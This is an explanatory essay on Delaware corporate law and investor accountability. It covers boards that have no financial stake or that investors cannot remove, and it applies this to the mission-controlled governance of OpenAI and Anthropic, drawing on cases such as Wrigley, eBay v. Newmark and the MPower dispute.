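# Accountability to investors when a board has no financial stake, and what it means for governing AI companies

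## How investors normally hold a board to account

A board of directors has legal authority over a company. Investors supply the company's money, most often by buying shares, and in an ordinary company they also choose the board. Accountability to investors starts with shareholders' power to replace directors they think are doing badly. A few companies that develop artificial intelligence work differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have each taken tens of billions of dollars from investors who cannot choose most of the directors. A body with a public mission chooses them instead, and pursuing that mission may at times cost the investors money.

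Both companies have their legal home in Delaware, as many large American businesses do, so the rules described here are Delaware's.

### The board and the share

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages a company's business or directs the people who manage it. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, explains that directors set long-term plans and hire and fire the senior executives. Shareholders vote on some major transactions, but they do not run the business, as Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, points out. An investor who wants the company to drop a product or close a laboratory has to persuade the directors or replace them.

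A board can legally have no financial stake in the company, because directors don't have to own shares unless the company's charter (the founding document it files with the state) or bylaws require it.

A share gives its holder a claim on money and, usually, a vote. Shareholders receive dividends when the board decides to pay them, and a portion of whatever remains if the company closes and settles its debts. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share has one vote unless the company's charter says otherwise. The code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter permits classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights, so investors who pay the same price can have the same claim on profits but very different voting power. Anthropic used this kind of structure when it went public in November 2026, selling Class A shares to the public and Class N shares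 to a group of business partners, all at $83 a share, according to its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (Anthropic, 2026), describes the two classes as identical except that Class A shares have one vote each, while Class N shares generally have none and can convert into Class A.

### Electing and removing directors

Stockholders normally elect directors at a meeting that the company must hold every year. If the board delays the meeting too long, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. When no date has been set, the limit is 13 months after the last meeting.

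The default voting rule gives shareholders only a weak check on directors. Directors win by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes take the seats, however few votes they get. Someone who runs unopposed can win with a handful of votes. Unless the company has adopted a stricter rule, shareholders who want to vote a director out need someone to go to the trouble and expense of putting forward a rival candidate.

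Shareholders can also remove directors between elections. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any director with or without cause, so they don't have to prove misconduct. On a staggered board, where only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders must show cause unless the charter provides otherwise. And where the charter gives one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

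This last exception matters a great deal for mission-driven companies. A company can create a special class of stock with the right to elect most of the board, and issue it to a body it has chosen for the purpose. Ordinary shareholders then cannot elect those directors or dismiss them for decisions that investors dislike, even if these shareholders own nearly all of the company's economic value.

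### Suing directors

Directors are fiduciaries, which means the law imposes duties on them because they hold power for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary company, they owe two duties to the corporation and its stockholders.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith in the best interests of the corporation and to keep their own interests out of their decisions. A director breaches it by pushing through an unfair deal with a business they own, profiting from confidential information, or taking unreasonable steps to keep their board seat. Knowingly breaking the law to make the company money also breaches the duty, even if shareholders gain.

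The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They must inform themselves of the material facts and critically examine what management tells them. Courts generally find a breach only if directors were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful person in their position would do. A company's charter may also exempt directors from paying damages for breaching this duty, but not for breaching the duty of loyalty.

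The business judgment rule makes it hard to hold a director liable for breaching these duties. If a majority of the directors had no conflicting interest in a decision, and they made it with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. If a majority did have a conflict, the directors generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the corporation, a much harder test to meet.

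The Federalist Society's *Shlensky v. Wrigley* retells the standard illustration, a case about the Chicago Cubs. In the 1960s the Cubs were losing money, and they were the only major-league team without night games at home. Philip Wrigley, the club's president and owner of about 80 percent of its stock, refused to install lights. A minority shareholder sued, alleging that Wrigley thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case because it found no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, and it declined to say whether the decision was a good one. The judges observed that a decent neighborhood might well be good for the club's property and attendance in the long run, and that the shareholder had not alleged that lights would bring in more than all their costs. They did not hold that directors may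 ignore shareholders' interests, but their willingness to imagine a business reason leaves directors a lot of room.

Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reports that Delaware courts hardly ever penalize boards unless there is self-dealing, and that some lawyers call the field "the law of director non-liability". According to *The Delaware Way*, the official justification is that rational stockholders want directors to take risks, and directors who fear a lawsuit after every failure will not. Lawsuits therefore work fairly well against directors who enrich themselves, but poorly against directors who are merely wrong. A director with no money in the company will seldom have the kind of conflict of interest that courts act on.

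### Selling the shares and refusing new money

Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell, as the Federalist Society's speaker points out. But selling doesn't remove any directors, and once the news is out the price already reflects the decision. Selling disciplines a board only through the share price. If many holders sell, directors who own stock lose money, the company raises less from any new shares, and an outsider may be able to buy a majority of the votes cheaply and install a new board. Unless the company needs cash, this has little effect on directors who own no stock and can't be replaced by a buyer of ordinary shares.

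Investors can also protect themselves by paying less for their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the company's listing that its public mission could lead some investors to discount the stock. A discount compensates buyers for the risk but does not by itself change what the board does.

Investors have more leverage when they refuse to put in new money. The board sets the price and terms of new shares, but it cannot make anyone buy them, so an investor with a large check can ask for conditions that existing shareholders could never win by a vote. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* describes such a bargain. OpenAI's business then operated under a nonprofit and capped what its investors could earn. In late 2024 several investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted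 into a more conventional company, with shares and no cap on profits. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The investors got their shares and the cap was removed, but the nonprofit kept the power that would have mattered most for control, which was appointing the whole board of the business.

Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company would ask the state officials who had agreed to that structure to modify it.

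Investors can pressure a board by withholding new funding only while the company needs money. Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before costs from its public offering and the accompanying private sale in November 2026. A company with that much money can disappoint investors for a while, but AI development is expensive enough that it may have to raise more from them later.

### Boards without owners

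A nonprofit can earn money and even own a profitable business, but it has no shareholders or other owners, and its board members may not take a share of its earnings. In Delaware, a nonprofit is usually a "nonstock" corporation, which the state's corporation code exempts from the rules on annual stockholder elections. Often the sitting directors choose their own successors. Because there are no shares to vote, sell or refuse to buy, the usual ways of disciplining a board are unavailable.

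The directors do owe duties, including a duty to pursue the organization's charitable purpose. The main enforcer is the state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) identifies the attorney general's office as the primary regulator of American nonprofits. More than one state's attorney general may have authority over the same nonprofit. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained on the Capitalisn't podcast episode *Profit or Purpose* (2025) that Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it incorporated there, and California's because nearly all of its charitable assets are in that state.

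An attorney general can investigate and sue and, in Chan Loui's view, can dismiss a board that neglects its purpose and appoint a new one. Individual directors face a much milder threat. When one of the hosts, the economist Luigi Zingales, asked her the worst that could happen to a board member personally, she mentioned removal and possible penalties, but conceded that insurance would probably cover the penalties unless the director had been totally negligent. She also thought a state might hesitate to confront a company that was then worth $300 billion and could move elsewhere.

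An attorney general acts for the public and for the charitable purpose, and has no particular duty to private investors. Suppose a nonprofit controls a business and delays a lucrative product because it judges the product unsafe. An investor in the business may lose a lot of money, but the nonprofit has served its charitable purpose, which is what the attorney general is there to enforce.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between an ordinary company and a nonprofit. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The difference from an ordinary board is clearest when control of a company is up for sale, because ordinary directors must then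 seek the best price reasonably available. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, by the lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), reports that in July 2026 the Court of Chancery held for the first time in a written decision that PBC directors do not have to. How much the balancing requirement achieves is open to dispute. Asked what such an aspirational commitment actually means, Chan Loui answered, "It's good PR." The PBC form changes what directors must consider but not how they are elected. Stockholders choose the board in the usual way unless the charter gives that power to someone else.

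### OpenAI, Anthropic and the question

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now runs its business through OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors. The company's funding comes largely from outside investors, including Microsoft and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC too. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and can remove a majority of its directors, and the company intends these trustees to have no financial interest in it. Its founders hold just over half of the votes for the remaining seats. Its investors are private backers, companies such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and, since its November 2026 listing on Nasdaq, anyone who buys the stock.

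Whether investors can discipline boards like these is mostly a question of fact. It depends on how much lawsuits, share prices and the need for cash can influence the board once investors can no longer choose most of the directors.

It is harder to say whether investors should be able to hold the board to account. A host of the podcast Capitalisn't argued that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI limits profit only when the profitable course is bad for humanity, and that investors should not be in charge in those cases. But those cases may be hard to identify. As Axios noted, the people running OpenAI's business can always argue that it needs more revenue to stay ahead of rivals, since humanity gains nothing if a purely commercial competitor wins. The host's argument also assumes that whoever holds control instead of investors will judge the mission correctly and act on it. If they misjudge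 it or run the company badly, investors lose money without any benefit to the public.

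## Owning shares, owing duties and being removable

People who call a board unaccountable to investors may mean that its directors own no shares, that they owe investors no legal duty, or that investors cannot replace them. In most companies the distinction doesn't matter. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it described the standard arrangement, in which stockholders elect and remove directors, can sue them for breaching their duties and often pay them in shares. All of this encourages directors to serve the stockholders' financial interests. But a company can have any one of these features without the others, and each affects directors differently.

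A director who owns shares has a personal reason to care about the company's value. If directors owe investors a legal duty, investors can sue over a breach. Investors who have the power to replace directors can use it without going to court or proving wrongdoing.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) count directors as accountable to investors only if investors can replace them, and call this functional accountability. They argue that "mission guardians", self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission, endanger both the investors and the mission when investors cannot remove them. Guardians may well owe fiduciary duties to the company and, through it, to investors, but Fried and Reiter think those duties do not stop the guardians of OpenAI, Anthropic or the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's from putting other goals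 ahead of profit.

Stake, duty and removability can combine in many ways:

| Type of company | Do those in control have a financial stake? | Do they owe investors a duty? | Can ordinary investors replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company that pays directors in shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary company that pays outside directors in cash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company whose founder holds high-vote shares, such as Meta | Yes, a large one | Yes | No |
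| PBC with a board majority elected by a mission trust, such as Anthropic | The trustees do not | The directors do, but must balance it against other interests | Not by an ordinary vote |
| Limited liability company whose contract waives duties and protects the managers' seats | Yes, if the managers own part of it | No | No |
| Nonprofit without investors | No | No | There are none |

The limited liability company is the extreme case. It is governed by a private contract, and Delaware law allows that contract to waive the managers' fiduciary duties almost completely. A manager could own half the company and still owe the other owners little beyond what the contract promises them.

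### Why investors want directors to own shares

The standard argument for giving directors a stake comes from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976). Suppose a founder owns all of a company and spends $100,000 of its money on a grander office. The founder bears the whole cost, so the office has to be worth at least $100,000 to them. After they sell 90 percent of the shares, the same office costs them $10,000, and the other shareholders pay the rest.

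Someone who owns a fraction *s* of a company loses *s* × *C* when a decision costs the company *C*. If the decision also brings them a personal benefit worth *B*, they gain from it whenever *B* is greater than *s* × *C*. The smaller their stake, the more of other people's money they will spend for a given benefit. Investors expect this, so they pay less for the shares or spend money on supervision. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what investors spend on monitoring, what managers spend on reassuring them, and the value still lost despite both.

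The benefit *B* can be the satisfaction of advancing a cause as well as a luxury. For a director with no shares, *s* is zero, so investors' losses don't reduce the director's own wealth, and even a slight gain for the mission outweighs them in that calculation. A conscientious director may still care about investors' losses, but for reasons other than ownership.

Reputation is one such reason. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) argues that organizations whose decision makers own little of them survive because they divide the work. Managers propose and carry out decisions, while a board approves them and checks the results. Outside directors do this partly to keep their standing as good judges of business. Their concern for reputation serves investors if the people whose opinion they value want roughly what investors want. But a trustee who made their name in AI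 safety may gain respect by delaying a product that investors want to sell.

Evidence that ownership improves performance is weaker than the theory suggests. *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) compared the ratio of market value to the cost of replacing assets across 371 of the largest American companies in 1980. The ratio rose as the board's combined stake went from nothing to 5 percent, fell between 5 and 25 percent, and rose slightly beyond that. A common explanation for the fall is that directors with a sizable block of votes become hard to remove but bear only a small part of the cost of their mistakes.

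A comparison at one date can't show whether directors' shareholdings affect performance, since directors may hold more stock in companies that are already doing well. In *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership and the Link Between Ownership and Performance*, Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999) followed companies over several years. Once they allowed for lasting differences between companies, they could not conclude that changes in managers' stakes affected performance. Both studies looked at conventional businesses, where directors with small stakes usually face ordinary elections, so they offer little evidence about directors who have no stake and whom investors can't remove.

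A stake makes directors bear part of the cost of a decision, but it doesn't make them want money more than other things. For example, Philip Wrigley owned most of the Chicago Cubs and still refused to install lights for night games.

### The case for having no stake

By the same arithmetic, directors without shares can be the better choice when a company's decisions affect outsiders. Anthropic's argument for its Trust starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public usually can't. Anthropic expects AI to create exceptionally large externalities, including national security risks and widespread economic disruption, and argues that the law has not caught up with them.

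Suppose releasing an AI model early would add $1 billion to a company's value and do $5 billion of damage to people who have no dealings with the company. A director who owns 0.1 percent of the company would gain $1 million and bear almost none of the damage. A director with no shares would give up no such gain by voting to wait.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders' power but left their missions exposed to "superstakeholders", such as employees and business partners with a large claim on future profits. These groups have a lot of bargaining power because AI companies depend heavily on scarce researchers and on the resources of big technology companies. If the chapter is right, appointing directors who own no shares removes one source of commercial pressure but leaves several others.

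The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who explained how a public company can lose its mission even if its shareholders value that mission. A buyer might offer a premium for a company it plans to run more profitably and less responsibly. A shareholder who would make an extra $1,000 by selling 100 shares might happily give up that money to keep the company as it is, if the choice were theirs alone. But their shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so by refusing they would probably lose the money without protecting the company. If most shareholders reason this way, the buyer wins. Directors who want to keep their seats may therefore adopt the more profitable policy before any buyer appears.

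Hart and Zingales suggested defenses for a founder who wants to prevent this, such as mission clauses in the charter, shares with unequal voting rights, and a permanent board like a charitable foundation's. All of them take power away from ordinary shareholders. The argument therefore supports boards that investors can't easily replace as well as boards with no financial stake, although a board can be one without being the other.

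Removing a director's financial reason to neglect the mission does not give them a reason to pursue it well. Investors can pay an ordinary director in shares because the share price roughly measures what investors want. Nobody has a comparable measure of benefit to humanity, and Fried and Reiter conclude that a company therefore can't reward guardians for achieving it. A director without a stake earns the same from the company whether they are diligent, lazy or badly mistaken.

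### What the directors of a PBC owe investors

Anthropic calls its trustees financially disinterested because it intends them to have no financial stake in the company. Corporate law uses the word differently. A court considers a director disinterested in a particular decision if they have no personal interest in it that stockholders in general don't share. Under Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning shares does not by itself give a director of a public benefit corporation a conflict of interest in balancing profit against the mission, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A founder on the board with billions of dollars in stock can therefore qualify for the same legal protection as a director who owns none.

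That protection is strong. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' profit, the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit, but Section 365(b) treats them as having met their duties to stockholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so someone who thinks an AI company has betrayed its promise to humanity can't sue its directors for failing to strike the balance. Only stockholders can, and they may profit when the company neglects its mission.

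A dispute over MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, shows how hard it is for investors to overcome this protection. In January 2025 MPower was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two investment funds, which already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock, offered new financing. In return, their existing debt would convert into shares at a price eventually set at $2.25, down from $15.50 in the company's previous financing round in 2021. The funds would then own nearly 85 percent of the stock, and the other stockholders' combined share would fall from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

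MPower's board left the decision on the deal to a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. A lawyer for the company recommended a stockholder vote, and two groups that together held more than half of the stock wrote to object and ask for one. The committee approved the deal without a vote eight days after the second letter. Those stockholders did not use whatever power they had to replace the board before the approval.

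Holders of nearly 30 percent of the stock sued, and the judge dismissed the case before trial. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) explained that the stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested but complained that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. That complaint concerned only their own financial interests, and they had alleged nothing about how the directors informed themselves of the other interests they had to balance. On this reasoning, investors who think a PBC has shortchanged them must also challenge how its board considered everyone else's interests.

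Cook left some arguments open to future plaintiffs. In a sale of control, Delaware courts normally apply "enhanced scrutiny", a test of whether the directors acted within the range of reasonableness. A version of that test might apply to PBCs, though Cook thought the MPower stockholders would almost certainly have lost under it. Stockholders might also argue that directors made no attempt to balance the three interests. Even then, under Section 365(c), unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies a charter's exemption from damages. If a company has such an exemption, as MPower did, its directors may owe no damages.

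One case can't settle all of this. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that before this decision there had been no direct case law on PBCs, which Delaware created in 2013. The MPower stockholders conceded a great deal, and their company was short of cash. The court did not have to consider a healthy PBC whose board knowingly gives up billions of dollars for its mission.

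### Who can sue

Stockholders need information before they can challenge a decision. Under Section 366, a PBC must give them a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or obtain outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

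Stockholders can also ask to inspect company records, and Cook criticized the MPower plaintiffs for not doing so. But the records may not help them, because a careful board can document much of its defense before anyone sues. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to note in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests, since this can serve as evidence that they did the balancing the law requires.

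Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2 percent or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue, whichever is less.

Anthropic is a good example of how much difference a listing makes. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for its public offering, the dollar threshold works out as follows:

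$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or 24,097 whole shares.

The percentage threshold would be far higher. Buyers took 1.127 billion shares in the offering, according to Anthropic. Two percent of those shares alone is about 22.5 million, worth almost $1.9 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. The number of shares needed to meet it falls as the price rises. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and at that price 17,938 shares would be enough.

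Before the listing, a stockholder would have needed the full 2 percent. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 2 percent stake would have cost about $19 billion if every share had been worth the same. Now a modest pension fund can meet the requirement on its own, and smaller holders can combine their shares. They still have to overcome the protection in Section 365(b), which did not change when the company went public.

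The threshold applies to suits to enforce the balancing requirement. Someone suing a director for taking the company's money doesn't need 24,097 shares, because that claim rests on the ordinary duty of loyalty.

### When an ordinary corporation puts its mission first

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have to seek the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may help other people only as a means to that end. They can't defend a decision by saying that they balanced profit against a public benefit. Courts rarely test whether directors follow this rule, but one did in 2010, in a dispute over craigslist, the classified-advertising site.

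*eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (Chandler, 2010) described craigslist as a profitable company that operated largely as a community service. Almost all advertisements were free, and craigslist charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark, the founder, owned 42.6 percent of the company, James Buckmaster, the chief executive, owned 29 percent, and eBay owned the other 28.4 percent. eBay had bought its shares in 2004 for $32 million, half of which went to a departing stockholder and the rest to Newmark and Buckmaster.

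In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as its agreement with craigslist allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. They then used their control of the board to adopt a "poison pill", a plan that kept eBay from buying more shares and made it hard for eBay to sell its stake as a single block. They also offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist the first right to buy their existing ones. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted the offer and eBay declined, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent. Finally, they staggered the board's elections so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director.

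Chandler canceled the poison pill. Newmark and Buckmaster said they adopted it to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy control from their heirs. Because directors can use poison pills to protect themselves, the court applied enhanced scrutiny, which required the two men to show that they had a proper purpose and had responded reasonably. Chandler found that they had really wanted to punish eBay. Even if they had been protecting the culture, they had not shown how doing so would create value for stockholders. Chandler held that because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

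Chandler also canceled the share offer, which restored eBay's full stake, but he left the staggered board in place, so eBay lost its guaranteed seat. Before the board was staggered, all three seats were open at once and stockholders could put all their votes behind one candidate, so 28.4 percent was enough to win a seat. With the elections staggered, Newmark and Buckmaster could outvote eBay for every seat. Chandler treated the change as an ordinary business decision, partly because the two men would have controlled the board either way.

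The ruling didn't require craigslist to charge for more advertisements, either. Chandler wrote that, when the business judgment rule applies, the court will not question rational judgments about how helping others eventually benefits stockholders. Wrigley had benefited from this kind of deference in the dispute over the Cubs' lights. Newmark and Buckmaster lost their poison pill because they openly rejected the aim of maximizing stockholders' wealth while defending a measure that courts examine closely. A court is much less likely to overrule a mission-minded board that says less about its motives, or whose policy might plausibly benefit stockholders in the long run.

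If craigslist had been a PBC, which Delaware did not yet allow, its directors could have legitimately weighed its service to the public against eBay's financial interests. They would still have had trouble defending the share offer, because they received new shares themselves. The PBC form gives directors far more protection when they sacrifice profit for a mission than when they use the mission as a pretext for a deal that benefits them.

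### The 2025 changes to stockholder suits

Delaware made conflicted deals easier to defend in 2025 by passing S.B. 21, which rewrote Section 144 of its corporation law. Greco and Guarnera explain that a deal is now generally safe from challenge if a disinterested board majority, a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested stockholders approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. When the conflict involves a controlling stockholder, either a disinterested committee or the disinterested stockholders generally have to approve. Both must approve only if the deal would take the company private. Before the change, controllers usually needed both approvals to avoid having to prove that a deal was entirely fair.

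If these conditions are met, stockholders can't win damages from the directors or a court order against them to undo the deal. S.B. 21 also limited the records that stockholders can usually inspect to mostly formal documents, such as minutes and board materials. This gives directors even more reason to follow the advice to keep careful minutes. Simmerman and colleagues note that the Delaware Supreme Court has upheld the new protection for conflicted deals.

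The new rule would not necessarily have saved Newmark and Buckmaster's share offer. They and eBay were craigslist's only stockholders, so approval by the disinterested stockholders would have required eBay's consent. A controller of a large public company can more easily get a deal approved, because a committee of independent directors can approve it instead. Founders and big investors who do business with a company they control therefore gain the most from S.B. 21. Mission directors gain less because they seldom have a financial conflict. If they delay a profitable product for safety reasons, the business judgment rule or Section 365(b) already protects them.

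### Founders whom investors cannot remove

Investors have long bought shares in companies whose boards they can't replace. Many technology founders keep control through dual-class shares, which carry unequal numbers of votes. At Meta, Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten, and the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the Class B shares. The founders of Ben & Jerry's also kept control this way after the company went public in 1984.

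Suppose a founder owns 13 percent of a company's shares, close to Zuckerberg's proportion, and the founder's shares carry ten votes each while everyone else's carry one. For every 100 shares in the company, the founder has 130 votes and the other holders have 87. The founder therefore controls about 60 percent of the vote and can elect the whole board even if every other shareholder votes against them.

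By Fried and Reiter's standard, such a founder has no functional accountability to public investors. Mission guardians can be more accountable in one respect. Anthropic set up its Trust with a "failsafe" that allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch. They describe guardians subject to one as partly insulated, and those not subject to one, as at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, as fully insulated. A supermajority may be very hard to assemble, but Meta's public investors could not remove Zuckerberg even if they all agreed.

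The founder's stake does give investors some protection. If a decision destroys $10 billion of the company's value, a founder with 13 percent loses $1.3 billion, while a guardian with no shares loses nothing. A founder may also accept a high enough offer for the company, which lets public investors sell at a premium too. Guardians without shares don't profit from a sale, so a higher price gives them no personal reason to accept a buyer they believe would harm the mission.

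The protection is incomplete, however. A founder with 13 percent of the shares and 60 percent of the votes bears only 13 cents of each dollar the company wastes, which is the problem Jensen and Meckling described. Investors also depend on the founder wanting to make money. Newmark and Buckmaster together owned nearly 72 percent of craigslist, so they bore most of the cost of leaving its advertisements free, and they were content to do so.

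Directors still have duties when founders control the company. Chandler treated Newmark and Buckmaster as controlling stockholders, who owe duties to the minority, because a voting agreement let them elect most of the board. Meta's directors also owe duties to its public stockholders. In the 2024 Meta case *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, which Cook quotes, the Court of Chancery said a traditional corporation's directors have a duty to maximize its long-term value for stockholders. Investors in an AI company that is a PBC with a mission-elected board have a weaker claim in court and little say in who runs the company.

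Anthropic combines a mission-elected board majority with founder control of the remaining seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' votes for those seats come mainly from a single share with no economic rights. Any financial stake the founders have comes from other shares, and they could sell some of those without reducing the votes attached to this one.

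## The argument that unremovable mission directors endanger investors

Unlike a founder with high-vote shares, mission guardians may lose nothing when the company does badly. When investors can't remove them either, Fried and Reiter see a danger that earlier critics of such boards mostly overlooked. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The company has a mission that conflicts sharply with profit.
2. When the two conflict, guardians can override investors.
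3. Investors cannot replace the guardians.
4. The mission is open-ended, so nobody can measure progress well enough to reward guardians for achieving it.
5. Guardians therefore have neither a boss nor an incentive to keep them on course. They may do too much, harming investors and even setting back the mission.

Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can normally give instructions, set the agent's pay or hire someone else. Shareholders can do roughly this with an ordinary board, but guardians act on behalf of society, which can't instruct them, set their pay or replace them.

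For Fried and Reiter, guardians fail when they cause "double trouble", harming investors and also bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Harm to investors alone is not a failure, because guardians who give up profit to advance the mission are doing their job. Ben & Jerry's risk is the risk of double trouble, and Fried and Reiter think it has materialized twice. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, then a subsidiary of Unilever, tried to end sales of its ice cream in territories that Israel controls, and Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors left.

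The size of the risk depends heavily on the third premise, because a kill switch leaves guardians only partly insulated from investors. Under OpenAI's 2025 charter, holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the business's directors in any 12-month period. Fried and Reiter still call OpenAI's guardians fully insulated, because the foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

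### Boards that give way

Most earlier writers worried that mission boards would do too little to protect the mission. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, examined ordinary companies whose leaders promise to look after workers, customers and the public as well as shareholders. As Fried and Reiter summarize it, the usual elections and share-based pay give these directors strong reasons to put shareholders first. This is partly an argument for guardians, because if investors' appointees won't protect a mission, someone else has to. Later critics doubted that changing who appoints the board would be enough.

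In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, written within weeks of Altman's dismissal, Tallarita (2023) drew five lessons from OpenAI's case. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), the first was that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both investors and executives. The second was that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. AI companies need a lot of cash, and those who provide it can ask for things in return.

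Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2025) identifies several ways a board can come under pressure to give safety a lower priority. Venture capitalists invest in stages, so they can press a start-up to do this before paying the next installment. Large technology companies can do the same when a start-up depends on them. A founder whom the company can't easily replace can also block a focus on safety.

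*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also describes pressure from superstakeholders, such as employees who own shares. In a sale that closed in February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Employees with that much at stake have a strong reason to resist a board that puts profit at risk. Microsoft also had leverage. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed without Microsoft's servers. Even if a charter takes votes away from investors, it can't stop engineers from leaving or suppliers from shutting off their servers.

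Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) are even more pessimistic, arguing in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* that directors who represent the public interest at companies such as OpenAI typically lack shareholders' backing or financial leverage, which leaves their influence "largely symbolic". In a lecture slide, Gadinis (2026) describes OpenAI's old nonprofit board as keeping formal control "until investors overwhelm it".

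If a board slowly retreats from its mission, few people have both the power and the motive to stop it. Anthropic's legal advisers say that large, long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the terms of its Trust. *Amoral Drift* points out that these stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy. At a nonprofit, state attorneys general have the right motive, but Tallarita thinks they are too busy and understaffed to police it properly.

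### Which failure to expect

Both criticisms start from the fact that the guardians have no stake, no shareholders behind them and a mission that nobody can measure. This doesn't push them toward doing too much or too little, so they are left to follow whichever pressure or conviction is strongest at the time. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians could fail either way.

A board is more likely to do too little when its decisions need other people's continued cooperation. Suppose guardians want to devote more of a company's computing power to safety research every year. They have to keep winning over executives, engineers and funders, and each time they can make a small concession that hardly anyone notices. Guardians may also hold back if the company's success benefits causes they care about. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI's business, and its directors decide which charitable projects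 to support with the proceeds. Fried and Reiter think this makes them somewhat less willing to sacrifice profit.

The opposite failure is more likely when a board can act alone and at once, by firing an executive or announcing a boycott, because the people affected respond only afterwards. *Amoral Drift* suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit board misjudged that response because it had no ordinary shareholders and was far from the daily work of the business. If so, this distance protected the directors from commercial pressure but also kept them from learning how employees and Microsoft would react.

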